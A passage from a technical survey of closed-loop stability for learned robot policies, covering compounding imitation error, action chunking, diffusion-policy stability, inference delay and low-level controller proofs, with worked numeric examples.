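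Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on their construction. With ordinary regression, closed-loop error rose during training even as error on held-out recordings fell. Random noise did better than every trained policy, because the stable plant keeps the effects of random pushes from building up. A diffusion policy did better than regression, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further.

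### Policies and data outside the theorem

A policy that isn't simple can avoid this lower bound. For example, suppose a plant's next state is either 2x + u or -2x + u, and the learner doesn't know which. Any fixed rule u = kx at least doubles the state on one of the two plants. But a policy that alternates between u = -2x and u = 2x reaches zero within two steps on either plant, although the state may first grow to four times its size. A policy with memory can work out the sign from a single step.

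Tossing a coin between the two responses also works, in the sense that the state is increasingly likely to have reached zero. After t steps, the chance that it has not is 2^(-t), but in that case it has grown by a factor of 4^t. This policy's randomness depends on the state, which a diffusion policy allows but a simple policy does not. Chunked policies are also outside the theorem, because each action in a chunk depends on an earlier state. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for the benefits of such policies preliminary. They also proved a weaker lower bound for a wider class of smooth random policies, in which the error comes from rare but large failures.

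If the plant may be unstable without control, none of these workarounds works in general. The lower bound is then of order 2^H ε, until it reaches a fixed level, and it holds for every policy, including those that are random, have jumps or use memory. For a horizon of 50 steps, the theorem needs at least 37 state variables. It therefore doesn't cover the plant in the running example, which has only one, but a robot handling several objects can easily have enough.

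Better recordings can still help when no better algorithm would. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region in every direction, and the policies are smooth, the error in the loop is at most proportional to H times the error on the recordings, plus a term for the edges of the region, where the recordings are sparse. The expert has to stabilise the plant, but the plant can be unstable without control. In the running example, demonstrations that start anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4 would reveal the slope of u = -3x.

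### Why executing chunks can stabilise a loop

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that executing actions in chunks can prevent compounding error on a stable plant, even though the robot acts without feedback during each chunk, which control engineers are usually wary of. A policy that reacts badly does less damage if it reacts less often, because the plant's stability shrinks the deviation between reactions.

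Suppose the next state is 0.9x + u and the network has learned the bad response u = -2x. If it computes a new action at every step, the state is multiplied by -1.1 each time, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.067 in 20 steps. Suppose instead that the network predicts chunks of four actions as if the next state were 2x + u. The same response would then bring the state to zero in one step, so the predicted chunk is (-2x, 0, 0, 0). On the real plant, the state after the whole chunk is -1.1 · 0.9³x, or about -0.80x. After 20 steps, the deviation has shrunk to 0.0033, even though the network's predictions assume the wrong plant and its response is wrong for the real one.

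The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the real plant is incrementally stable, that the policy has a finite Lipschitz constant, and that the predicted chunk consists of the actions some policy would take while stabilising some imagined plant. The imagined plant doesn't have to resemble the real one. If the executed chunks are long enough, the squared error along the trajectory is at most a constant times the squared error on the recordings, and the constant does not grow with the length of the task.

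The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the policy's strength. In the example, chunks of two steps are enough for u = -2x. If the response is u = -10x and the imagined plant is 10x + u, the loop needs 22 steps, or 45 with 100 in place of 10. Only executed actions count towards this length, so a robot that predicts 50 actions but observes again after executing each one gets no benefit from this theorem.

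Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction on a simulated task in which a robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. They trained networks on 100 expert runs to predict action sequences of different lengths, and varied how many of the predicted actions the robot executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting further ahead mattered much less. The networks received the full state instead of images, and the expert was deterministic. The benefit therefore can't come only from handling missing information or conflicting demonstrations, which are common explanations for why chunking works.

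On an unstable plant, chunking can do the opposite. Suppose a network plans for the example plant dx/dt = 2x + u, but the true drift is 2.5x. Continuous feedback with u = -3x would still converge, since dx/dt = -0.5x. If the network instead computes the input for a whole chunk in advance, u = -3x₀e^(-t), where x₀ is the state at the start of the chunk, convergence depends on the chunk's duration. After 0.3 seconds the state is 0.94x₀, so repeated chunks converge slowly. After 0.5 seconds it is 1.02x₀, so they diverge. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking ruined performance in simulations of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with no stabilising controller underneath.

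### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For plants that are stable only with the expert in control, Zhang and colleagues add a random push to the expert's command as the plant executes it, but record the command the expert intended. In the running example, a push might move the state from 0 to 0.05, where the expert responds with -0.15. One such pair of state and command is enough to rule out u = 0.

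Half of the recordings should have no added noise, because in a nonlinear system random pushes shift the average path away from the expert's normal path. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which training only on noisy recordings leaves a squared error proportional to σ⁴, where σ is the noise level, however much data is used. With an equal mixture of noisy and noise-free recordings, if the plant and policies are smooth and σ isn't too large, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times T/σ² times the squared error on the recordings, where T is the number of steps. Within the allowed range, larger noise therefore gives a better bound.

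Adding noise through the inputs is a weaker requirement than spreading the data in every direction. A learned policy's mistakes also enter the plant through its inputs, so the noise moves the state furthest along the directions in which mistakes would grow most. The recordings therefore contain the most information about those directions.

In the HalfCheetah tests, the noise moved each of six commands by about 0.4 on a scale from -1 to 1. A network trained on the noisy commands failed badly, but one trained on the intended commands improved. The method performed about as well as DAgger, in which the expert repeatedly supplies the right action for states the learner has reached, and it needed only one round of recording. It may suit real robots less well, because random pushes are undesirable while a robot handles a glass, and the theorem requires smoothness, which contact between objects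 lacks.

### Which plant the network controls

Whether a robot's plant counts as stable depends on what the network commands. If the network commands positions and a low-level controller moves the joints there, two arms that start in different postures and receive the same commands end up in the same posture. In free air, the arm with its controller can then meet the chunking theorem's stability assumption. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, by Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, also relies on a lower control layer. Simchowitz and colleagues describe the paper's guarantee for generative imitators as combining stabilisation around trajectories with targeted changes to the training data.

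Two common features of robot tasks, relative position commands and movable objects, break the assumption. Many VLAs command changes in position, such as "one millimetre to the left". Two arms that start a centimetre apart and receive the same changes stay a centimetre apart. A bias of one millimetre per step adds up to 10 centimetres in 100 steps unless the network corrects it. Similarly, if a cup stands five centimetres further left than in the recordings, the same motor commands won't bring it back to the recorded position. A proof for the arm therefore doesn't cover the arm and the cup together.

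The chunking theorem also assumes that each of the network's chunks comes from a stable imagined loop, and nobody has shown this for a VLA. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to enforce this but suggest regularisation during training or a hierarchical design.

### A diffusion policy that acts before it has finished

A diffusion policy normally completes all its refinement steps before the robot moves. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, studied a faster version in which the robot acts after each step, so the action and the plant change together. Their plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the demonstrated actions have a normal distribution with mean -Kx and standard deviation σ. The score then pulls the action towards the expert's average:

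du/dt = -(1/σ²)(u + Kx).

Writing λ for 1/σ² and eliminating u gives

d²x/dt² + (λ - A) dx/dt + λ(BK - A)x = 0.

This is the equation of a damped weight on a spring, and it is stable exactly when both coefficients are positive. A positive spring coefficient requires BK > A, so the expert's own loop must be stable. A positive damping coefficient requires λ > A, or σ < 1/√A when A is positive.

The paper's illustration uses the same numbers as the running example, A = 2, B = 1 and K = 3, so the limit is σ < 0.707. At σ = 0.5 the damping is 2 and the state's oscillations shrink, while at σ = 1 the damping is -1 and they grow. Widely varying demonstrations pull the action only weakly, so it lags behind the state.

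The figure 0.707 is less general than it looks. Lauzier and colleagues also derive a version with the diffusion coefficient g and the ratio α between the speed of refinement and the speed of the plant:

σ < g√(α/A).

With g = 1 and refinement ten times faster, the limit rises to 2.24. The condition depends on whether the action settles faster than the plant drifts, so σ alone can't measure the quality of a set of demonstrations. If a conventional diffusion policy finishes refining while the plant barely moves, the limit is so high that it hardly matters.

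The analysis also omits the random term that real diffusion adds at every step. With g = 1 and σ = 0.5, restoring this term makes the state fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. These fluctuations are large enough that a motor limited to |u| ≤ 1 soon loses control. Lauzier and colleagues list the omission as a limitation, along with the linear plant and the lack of tests with images.

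Their extension to many dimensions contains an error. For demonstrations that vary equally in all directions, they state two conditions: σ must be below 1/√m, where m is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, and the symmetric part of A - BK must have only negative eigenvalues. The symmetric part of a matrix is its average with its mirror image across the diagonal. These conditions do not guarantee stability. Take two copies of the running plant, so that A is twice the identity matrix and B is the identity matrix, and let K have rows (3, -2) and (2, 3). The expert's loop spirals into the target, and its distance from the target shrinks as e^(-t). With σ = 0.5, both conditions hold, and the coupled system obeys

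d²x/dt² + 2 dx/dt + 4Mx = 0, where M has rows (1, -2) and (2, 1).

The eigenvalues of M are 1 ± 2i, so the growth rates s satisfy s² + 2s + 4 ± 8i = 0. One solution has a real part of about 0.66, so deviations double roughly every second. Deviations grow because M isn't symmetric. The action lags behind a rotating state, so part of each push points along the rotation and adds energy to it. This loop is stable only when σ is below 0.366, about half the stated limit. The conditions are sufficient if A - BK is symmetric, and the one-dimensional result is correct. In other linear cases, an engineer can compute the eigenvalues of the full system.

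### Evidence from a real arm

In the 2026 study *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mathilde Hochedel and Marc Lalonde tested three policies on a UR5e arm: OpenVLA, which predicts action tokens about three times a second; its regression-based successor, OpenVLA-OFT; and a much smaller behaviour-cloning network that takes one image and the robot's state as input. The tasks included putting an apple in a bowl or a pot, and each of the six demonstration sets contained 30 to 120 episodes.

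| Policy | On recorded data | When its own actions determined the next input |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA as supplied | Right shape, but movements 30–40% too small | Moved in one direction, then stalled |
| OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned | Smooth and plausible over short stretches | Drifted progressively away |
| Small cloning network | Close match | Drifted, but only to a limited extent |

On one recorded episode, OpenVLA's raw path had a root-mean-square error of nearly 20 centimetres. After fine-tuning, it predicted its training actions with 100 percent accuracy, but training looked much the same when the images were all black. The network had apparently learned to produce typical movements without using the images. On the real arm, OpenVLA as supplied followed much the same path even when the testers moved the objects.

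These results agree with the theory but don't test it cleanly. Hochedel and Lalonde report neither the number of trials nor the success rates, and they attribute the failures partly to mismatched coordinate frames, timing and image processing. The small cloning network is the closest of the three to the simple policies of the lower bound, yet it drifted least. The actions were changes in position, so the chunking theorem would not have covered OpenVLA-OFT even without the other problems.

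Lyu and colleagues tested in simulation how well different generators recover from disturbed actions. For a short part of each episode, they added noise to the robot's movements and interfered with its gripper, and in the harder settings they overwrote some commands. OpenVLA-OFT then succeeded in 39 percent of episodes, GR00T in 31, π0 in 29 and FAST in 24. Lyu and colleagues' own model, DS-VLA, kept 87 percent under disturbance. Without disturbances it achieved 91.6 percent, and all the others except GR00T did better. Because Lyu and colleagues designed both the test and DS-VLA, an independent group should repeat the comparison. Still, the other four types of generator all lost more than half their successes, so choosing diffusion or flow matching does not by itself make a robot robust.

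### A bound that requires nothing from the network

For a stable plant, an engineer can prove one useful property without knowing anything about the action generator. Suppose the next state is 0.9x + u and a line of ordinary code clips every action to |u| ≤ 0.1. Then

|x| ≤ 0.9^t |x₀| + 1

after t steps from x₀, whatever the network outputs. For a position-controlled arm in free air, clipping the commanded positions plays the same role. This keeps the deviation bounded, but it doesn't make the arm converge or complete a task.

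To show that the arm also stays close to the expert's path, the engineer needs one of the imitation theorems, a plant and policy that satisfy its assumptions, and an error measured on suitable recordings. The result then bounds only the average error over the starting situations that the recordings represent, so the arm can still stray far from the path after a rare start. For the unstable plant in the running example, clipping to |u| ≤ 1 does not bound the deviation, because a few full-strength pushes in the wrong direction can carry the state past 0.5.

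## Inference delay and the time between decisions

An engineer can analyse timing, like clipping, without knowing anything about the network's weights. The engineer measures how long the model takes to compute a chunk and how long the robot follows it, then uses control theory to derive stability conditions from those times. Each action responds to an old observation because the plant keeps moving while the model computes. Between decisions, the plant also runs on commands that don't account for anything that has happened since the last observation. The running example can show these two effects separately. Its motor has no limit here unless stated otherwise.

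### Acting on an old observation

Suppose the controller updates continuously but receives the state τ seconds late:

dx/dt = 2x(t) - 3x(t - τ).

If the delay is short, deviations still die out. If it is long, the push arrives out of step with the state and oscillations grow. At the boundary, the state oscillates at constant size, as x = cos(ωt). Substituting this into the equation and matching the sine and cosine terms gives

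3 cos(ωτ) = 2 and 3 sin(ωτ) = ω.

Squaring and adding these gives 9 = 4 + ω², so ω = √5 and τ = arccos(2/3)/√5, or about 0.38 seconds. The loop is stable for any shorter delay and unstable for any longer one. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the general rule that the longest extra delay a loop can tolerate is its phase margin divided by its crossover frequency. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a signal goes round the loop and returns at its original size. The phase margin is the further lag, measured as an angle, that would make that signal reinforce itself. In this loop, the crossover frequency is √5 radians per second and the phase margin is 48 degrees.

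For u = -kx(t - τ), the limit on the delay τ is arccos(2/k)/√(k² - 4). It is 0.14 seconds for a gain of 10 and 0.48 seconds for a gain of 2.1. It approaches 0.5 as k falls to 2, so no proportional gain tolerates more than half a second of delay. Lower gains tolerate more delay but magnify the camera's errors more.

Controllers with memory can tolerate longer delays, but only up to a limit. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives the known limit for a plant with a single unstable mode that grows as e^(pt). No linear controller with fixed parameters can stabilise this plant for every delay from zero to beyond 2/p, which is one second in the running example.

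That limit applies to a controller that must work across a range of delays. If the delay is known exactly, the controller can use the commands it has already sent to predict the state when its next command takes effect, and respond to that predicted state. After the first τ seconds, the loop then behaves like dx/dt = -x, however long the delay. But the prediction leaves out disturbances. A constant disturbance D shifts the final state by D with no delay, by 3.6D with a delay of half a second, and by 10.6D with a delay of one second.

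### Running between decisions

Now suppose there is no delay, but the controller computes u = -3x only once every T seconds and holds it in between. Solving the equation over one interval gives

x(next) = (1.5 - 0.5e^(2T)) x(now).

The factor lies between -1 and 1 when e^(2T) is below 5, which means T is below ln(5)/2, or about 0.80 seconds. At half a second the factor is 0.14, and at one second it is -2.2, so the state overshoots further with each decision.

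Robots face both inference delay and a gap between decisions, so checking the two limits separately isn't enough. If the model starts a new inference as soon as the last one ends, each command is already T seconds old when the motor starts to hold it for another T seconds. That loop converges only if T is below ln(5/3)/2, or about 0.26 seconds. At T = 0.3 seconds, which is well within both separate limits, deviations grow by about 11 percent per decision.

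With a perfect model, an action chunk could cover the whole return to zero, but it can't correct for a jolt that comes after the observation. In the running example, the effect of such a jolt grows by a factor of e^(2T) during T seconds of open-loop execution, which is 2.7 in half a second and 7.4 in one second. Because the motor is limited to |u| ≤ 1, the loop can't recover if the effect grows too large before the next correction. If the state is at the target and the next correction is 0.6 seconds away, the motor can still recover from a jolt of 0.1, which grows to 0.33, but not from a jolt of 0.2, which grows to 0.66.

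Disturbances don't grow this way in a plant that is stable by itself. If dx/dt = -x + u, a disturbance shrinks to 61 percent of its size in half a second without any control. Ringh and colleagues note that such a plant has no maximum delay, since a controller that does nothing is stable at any delay. A strong controller can still make the loop unstable. With u = -3x(t - τ), this happens when the delay exceeds 0.68 seconds, while any gain below 1 is safe at every delay. A position-controlled arm in free air is stable in this way, so it can stop and wait for a slow model, unlike a robot balancing on two legs.

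### How long current models take

π0.5 takes 76 milliseconds to compute a chunk on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, according to Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. Each chunk has 50 actions and covers one second. With the extra computation of their own method, plus the network connection and image processing, the total came to 109 milliseconds for a fixed robot and 139 for a mobile one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds for its model on the same card.

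SmolVLA, with about 600 million parameters, is much smaller than π0.5, but it took 405 milliseconds on an older graphics card in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026). *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 206 milliseconds for SmolVLA and 150 for π0.5. The same model's delay can therefore differ by a factor of two between installations, so a stability claim has to include the hardware, software and network.

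Calculated inference times cannot replace measured ones, because real systems tend to run slower than the calculations predict. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates latency from the arithmetic and memory traffic a model requires, and notes that real systems have achieved 68 to 75 percent of the performance such estimates predict. Agouzoul uses that paper's estimate of 31 milliseconds for π0 to generate an action chunk on an RTX 4090. But Black and colleagues quote a figure of 46 milliseconds for π0 to process just its images and text on the same type of card.

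Inference often adds less delay than the time between decisions. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure staleness, the average time between taking an image and executing an action based on it. For a robot that executes H actions per chunk with an inference delay of L control steps, staleness is (H - 1)/2 + L steps. With 25 actions per chunk, 50 actions per second and a delay of six steps, staleness is 18 steps, or 0.36 seconds, and the last action in each chunk is executed 0.6 seconds after its image was taken. Halving the inference time would reduce the average by only a sixth. Executing fewer actions per chunk would help more, but it requires more computation and weakens chunking's protection against imitation error.

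### Computing while the robot moves

In synchronous execution, the robot executes the actions it will use from one chunk, then stops and waits for the next chunk. Asynchronous execution starts computing the next chunk before those actions run out, so the robot always has an action to execute. The simplest version switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives, which can cause a jolt. If the old chunk steers left around an obstacle and the new one steers right, the command jumps from one path to the other.

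Real-time chunking, the method in the 2025 paper by Black and colleagues, makes the new chunk continue from the old one. For π0.5 it works like this:

1. The robot executes at least 25 actions. The program then starts computing a new chunk from the latest observation, while the robot continues with the old chunk.
2. The program forecasts the delay as the longest of the last ten delays. If the forecast is six steps, the robot will execute six more old actions before the new chunk is ready, so the program treats those six as fixed.
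3. The model generates 50 new actions from random numbers in five refinement steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished chunk and pulls it toward the old one. The pull is strongest for the six fixed actions, fades over the next 19, and is absent for the last 25, which extend beyond the old plan.
4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips the actions whose time has passed and continues from there.

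Black and colleagues tested this on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts, with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. The robot's rate of progress did not fall, even with a total delay of over 300 milliseconds. Synchronous execution slowed steadily as delay increased. Averaging overlapping chunks, an older remedy, made the arms oscillate so strongly under either added delay that it triggered the robot's protective stop. Each task and setting had only ten trials, but the difference in speed from synchronous execution was statistically significant at both added delays.

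Pulling the new plan toward the old one takes computing time, which adds to the delay the method is meant to handle. It raised π0.5's inference time from 76 to 97 milliseconds in the original tests, and by a factor of 1.79 in *Same Path, Less Time*. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that moves this work into training. The network receives the next few correct actions as input and learns to generate only the rest, for random delays of up to 200 milliseconds. On box building and espresso making with π0.6, this version performed about as well as the original method and reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. *RAVEL* (2026) instead spreads the refinement over successive control steps. At each step, it refines a whole queue of future actions once, releases the first and adds a new random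 one at the end.

Agouzoul compared several methods with SmolVLA on simulated tabletop tasks. The approximate success rates were these:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks without correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training, delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 8 or 16 steps | 57–61% | 55–56% |
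| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Real-time chunking did far worse here than on the real arms, so its tolerance of delay doesn't carry over to every model and chunk length. VLASH predicts the robot's state at the start of the new chunk and gives it to the model, much like the predicting controller for the running example. The test overstates its performance, because it supplied true future states from recordings, which a real robot wouldn't have. A2C2 adds a small network that corrects every action using the newest image, in about 7 milliseconds. In control terms this seems the most promising approach, because it restores feedback at every step instead of only smoothing the joins between chunks.

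### Moving targets

Most of these tests involve objects that stay still until the robot touches them. Wen and colleagues used a moving target. At 10 centimetres per second, a 100-millisecond delay with synchronous execution reduced π0.5's success rate at setting a bowl on a plate from 71.5 to 40.5 percent. Its success rate at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5 to 74 percent.

Placing the bowl on the moving plate requires accuracy to within about 3 centimetres, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. Dropping an object into a moving basket allows a much larger error, but pauses make the arm fall behind. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, asynchronous execution raised π0.5's success rate on the basket task from 48.5 to 81.5 percent, even though the average staleness was the same. GR00T N1.7's success rate rose only from 30 to 32 percent, perhaps because that model already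 struggled with the basket's new starting positions.

Wen and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats delay as extra target speed. In their fit for π0.5, a 100-millisecond delay makes setting the bowl down as hard as if the plate moved about 46 percent faster. Across the four tasks, the formula's predictions were typically within 6 percentage points of the measured success rate. The formula is useful for choosing hardware, but it only predicts success on tasks someone has already measured, and it doesn't bound how far the arm can stray.

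Real-time chunking also has no stability theorem. It makes the commands more continuous but does not ensure that they are correct. With 25 actions per chunk and a delay of six steps, the policy still takes about 0.6 seconds to respond to a jolt that comes just after an observation. In that time, a deviation in the running example would more than triple.

### Why the average latency is not enough

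Suppose the controller in the running example decides every 0.1 seconds, 100 times in a row, and then stalls once for two seconds while the motor holds the last command. The average interval is 0.12 seconds, far below the limit of 0.80 seconds. But if the stall begins at x = 0.1, the state ends up at -2.6, and the loop never recovers if the motor is limited to |u| ≤ 1, although it would without that limit.

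Some models stall between decisions. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. In 30 runs, the model took a median of 6.1 seconds per decision, with a mean of 10.5 and a maximum of 48.8. Badly formatted output forced a retry in about a tenth of cases.

Models that generate chunks directly have much steadier inference times, but the published figures don't establish an upper bound. Black and colleagues give means and standard deviations from 50 inferences during a real run, and Agouzoul gives a 95th percentile from 100. A robot that computes two chunks a second makes 7,200 inferences an hour. A stall that affects one inference in a thousand would probably not appear in a sample of 50, but it would happen about seven times an hour. Sharing a computer among robots also adds delay. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026) measures how many robots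 a server can support if they run out of actions at no more than 1 percent of control steps. At 50 steps a second, that allows one missing action every two seconds on average, and the missing actions may be consecutive.

Real-time chunking forecasts the inference delay, but the forecast is not an upper bound. If an inference takes longer than any of the last ten, the robot continues past the actions the program had fixed, and the new chunk may not line up with the motion already under way. The old chunk runs out after half a second.

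Irregular timing also makes motion rougher. *JitterVLA* (Ogunwoye, Seyidov and colleagues, 2026) replayed the same commands to a simulated arm with different delays. Constant delays of 200 and 400 milliseconds left the peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) almost unchanged, but a 200-millisecond spread in the delays raised it by about 16 percent. In a replay, a constant delay only shifts the motion in time, because the commands don't depend on how the arm moves. But in the running example's closed loop, a constant delay of 400 milliseconds would cause instability.

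Stability can be analysed under irregular timing if there is a worst-case bound. In the running example without delay, V = x² falls at every decision if each interval is below 0.80 seconds, whatever the pattern. With more state variables, checking each interval length separately isn't enough, because a system that alternates between two individually stable rules can diverge. *Improved stability conditions for systems under aperiodic sampling* (2021) gives tests for linear systems that cover every pattern of intervals up to a known maximum.

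An engineer can even allow some missed deadlines. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) analyses loops that miss at most a stated number of deadlines in any run of a given length. Suppose the running example has a deadline every 0.3 seconds and holds the old command after a miss. Two misses in a row leave a gap of 0.9 seconds, over which the deviation grows by a factor of 1.52. The next interval, if it is on time, multiplies the deviation by 0.59, so it still shrinks by 10 percent over the two intervals. The engineer still needs a basis for the limit on misses. For car controllers, *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) derives the longest delay from the worst-case response time of a program on a processor with known tasks. There is no comparable figure for a graphics processor at the other end of a wireless link.

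The engineer can instead impose a bound on the delay with a timer that rejects any chunk arriving after its deadline and hands control to a simpler controller on the robot. This limits the age of every action the robot executes, however slow the model or the network becomes. For an arm in free air, the simpler controller may only have to hold the arm in position. For an unstable plant, it must stabilise the state by itself, and it must take over while the state is still close enough to equilibrium for the motor to bring it back.

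## The low-level controller and the robot's mechanics

The low-level controller usually has the strongest stability proof of any part of the robot, because its formula fits on one line, it needs no camera, and the arm's equations are known from mechanics. It holds the arm still when the foundation model's output is late, and otherwise follows the positions the model commands, so a proof about it also bounds how far a bad command can disturb the motion.

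### Gravity compensation and joint feedback

Let q be the list of joint angles, v the joint speeds and q* the angles the arm should reach. A standard controller sets the motor torques to

τ = g(q) - K(q - q*) - Dv.

The term g(q) is gravity compensation, the torque that exactly holds up the arm's weight in its current posture. The other two terms form a PD controller like π0.7's, in which the stiffness K acts as a spring at each joint and D as a damper. A suitable Lyapunov function is the arm's kinetic energy plus the energy in these virtual springs:

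V = ½ vᵀM(q)v + ½ (q - q*)ᵀK(q - q*),

where M(q) is the arm's inertia. In the derivative, gravity cancels against its compensation and the spring terms cancel each other, which leaves dV/dt = -vᵀDv. The energy therefore falls whenever the arm moves. The arm can stay at rest only where the springs are relaxed, which is at q*, so it converges from every posture and speed.

The controller needs the arm's weight but not its inertia. The proof assumes a fixed target, a base bolted to the floor, and a motor at every joint that never reaches its torque limit. An unexpected load does limited harm. Suppose the hand picks up a 1-kilogram bottle half a metre from a joint with a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian. The arm remains stable, but when it is horizontal the bottle adds about 4.9 newton-metres of torque, so the joint sags by about 0.05 radians and the hand rests about 2.5 centimetres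 too low.

### Impedance control and passivity

A stiff position controller presses hard when something blocks its way. Impedance control instead lets the designer choose how the hand responds to force. In one direction, with the hand at p, its target at p* and an outside force F, the controller makes the hand obey

m · dv/dt + bv + k(p - p*) = F.

The hand then behaves like a mass m attached to a spring of stiffness k and a damper with coefficient b. If k is 500 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons moves the hand 2 centimetres.

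A component is passive if it can't give out more energy than it started with plus what it has received. Here the energy is E = ½mv² + ½k(p - p*)², and for a fixed target

dE/dt = Fv - bv² ≤ Fv,

where Fv is the power that the outside force supplies. Walls, cups and shirts are passive too, because they have no motors. When the hand touches one of them, any energy that one side gains comes from the other, so the total can't grow. This argument needs no model of the object, so it covers even a crumpled shirt. People and other robots can supply energy of their own, so it doesn't cover them. It also bounds only the energy. A hand pressed against a wall is passive and will never reach a target behind the wall.

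The foundation model can add energy by moving the target. If the target jumps 10 centimetres while the hand is at rest, the virtual spring gains 2.5 joules. A jump like this at every chunk switch, twice a second, could add 5 joules every second. An engineer can limit this by setting an energy budget, adding up the work that the moving target does, and slowing the target when the budget runs out.

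Digital control adds energy as well. A program that updates the spring force every T seconds applies a force that is, on average, T/2 out of date. The spring resists slightly too little as the hand presses in and pushes slightly too hard as it comes out. To absorb this extra energy, the mechanism needs physical damping of more than kT/2, where k is the spring's stiffness. For the spring of 500 newtons per metre, that is 0.25 newton-seconds per metre at 1,000 updates a second, but 5 at 50 updates a second. This is one reason to run the low-level controller much faster than the network.

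### Contraction and the tube around a path

Passivity bounds the energy, but a designer usually also wants to know where the hand will be. A loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories under the same command approach each other exponentially. Let A be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop's equations, and let M be a positive definite matrix, possibly varying with the state, that defines how to measure distance. The condition, as Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, give it, is that

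AᵀM + MA + dM/dt + αM ≤ 0

at every state, where "≤ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The squared distance between two trajectories then falls at least as fast as e^(-αt). For the tracking loop dx/dt = -x + r, A is -1. With M = 1, the condition becomes -2 + α ≤ 0, so α can be 2 and the distance itself falls as e^(-t).

Contraction analysis does not require a known equilibrium, so it suits a robot whose target keeps moving. If a contracting loop could follow a path exactly without disturbances, then under bounded disturbances it stays within a tube of bounded radius around that path. In the example, the earlier input-to-state bound gives a tube of radius D. Contraction is close to the incremental stability that the chunking theorem assumed. *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) notes that engineers can combine contracting components into larger contracting systems if the connections meet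 certain conditions. It also identifies flaws in earlier published stability proofs for recurrent networks.

In the running example, the loop stops contracting when the motor saturates. At full push the loop is dx/dt = 2x - 1, so A is +2 and trajectories move apart. The designer has to keep the motor away from its limit, and can do so by limiting the reference.

### Limiting the reference

Let the foundation model propose any target it likes. A few lines of ordinary code turn the proposal into a reference r that changes by at most 0.1 per second and stays within 0.35 of zero. The controller for the plant dx/dt = 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1, is

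u = -3(x - r) - 2r.

The last term cancels the drift that the plant would have at r. Writing e for the tracking error x - r gives

de/dt = -e - dr/dt.

When the error e is 0.1, the feedback reduces it at a rate of 0.1 and changes in the reference r can increase it at a rate of at most 0.1, so the error can't grow past 0.1. The same holds at -0.1, so a state that starts within 0.1 of r stays within 0.1 of it. The required push is at most 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.35 = 1, which is within the motor's limit, and x never goes beyond 0.45, which is inside the region from which the motor can recover.

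The proof makes no assumption about the network, so the bound would hold even if the model output random numbers, or stopped responding while r stayed where it was. For a general speed limit R and range L, the proof requires 3R + 2L ≤ 1. Doubling the speed limit to 0.2 reduces the range to 0.2, while halving it to 0.05 extends the range to 0.425. An outside disturbance of up to D widens the tube to R + D and changes the condition to 3(R + D) + 2L ≤ 1.

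The guarantee requires the reference to move slowly, taking 3.5 seconds to go from 0 to 0.35. It also doesn't ensure that the reference is sensible, just as the earlier tracking proof didn't ensure that the target was well chosen. The hot surface between 0.2 and 0.3 in the earlier example is within the permitted range, and the controller will follow a reference onto it.

### Checking a generative planner's path before following it

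If the planner's path is known in advance, a verifier can check the tube around it for collisions. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) does this for planners with millions of parameters, which are too large to verify directly. The method samples a path from the planner and holds it fixed. A small neural network then tracks the path, using the differences between the current state and the next few points on the path. Because the path is a fixed list of numbers, the verifier only has to analyse the plant and the small network.

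The program writes out all 100 time steps of the loop as one computation graph. Given a box of starting states and a limit on disturbances, it uses the same kind of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN to compute a box for each step that contains every state the robot could be in. If all the boxes avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal, every run that starts in the given box, with disturbances within the limit, is safe and reaches the goal.

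The largest system was a simulated three-dimensional quadcopter with 12 state variables, following a path around a sphere generated by a diffusion model. The tracking network had two hidden layers of eight neurons. The proof took 36 minutes to compute, even though it covers only one path, for five seconds, from a small box of starting states. Those limits make it easier than a Lyapunov proof, which nobody has completed for the 12-state neural quadrotor controller described earlier. For a planar quadcopter with six state variables, each path took about two minutes on average.

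That is too slow to do in flight, so the method prepares a library of verified paths in advance. When the robot has to move, the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the closest one in the library. If each sampled path has a 10 percent chance of being close enough to the proposal, 30 samples are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding one that is, provided that nearby paths can also be verified.

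For the planar quadcopter, Nath and colleagues compared safety rates from the same set of starting states:

| Planner | Plan executed without feedback | Plan followed by the tracking controller | Verified plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow matching | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |

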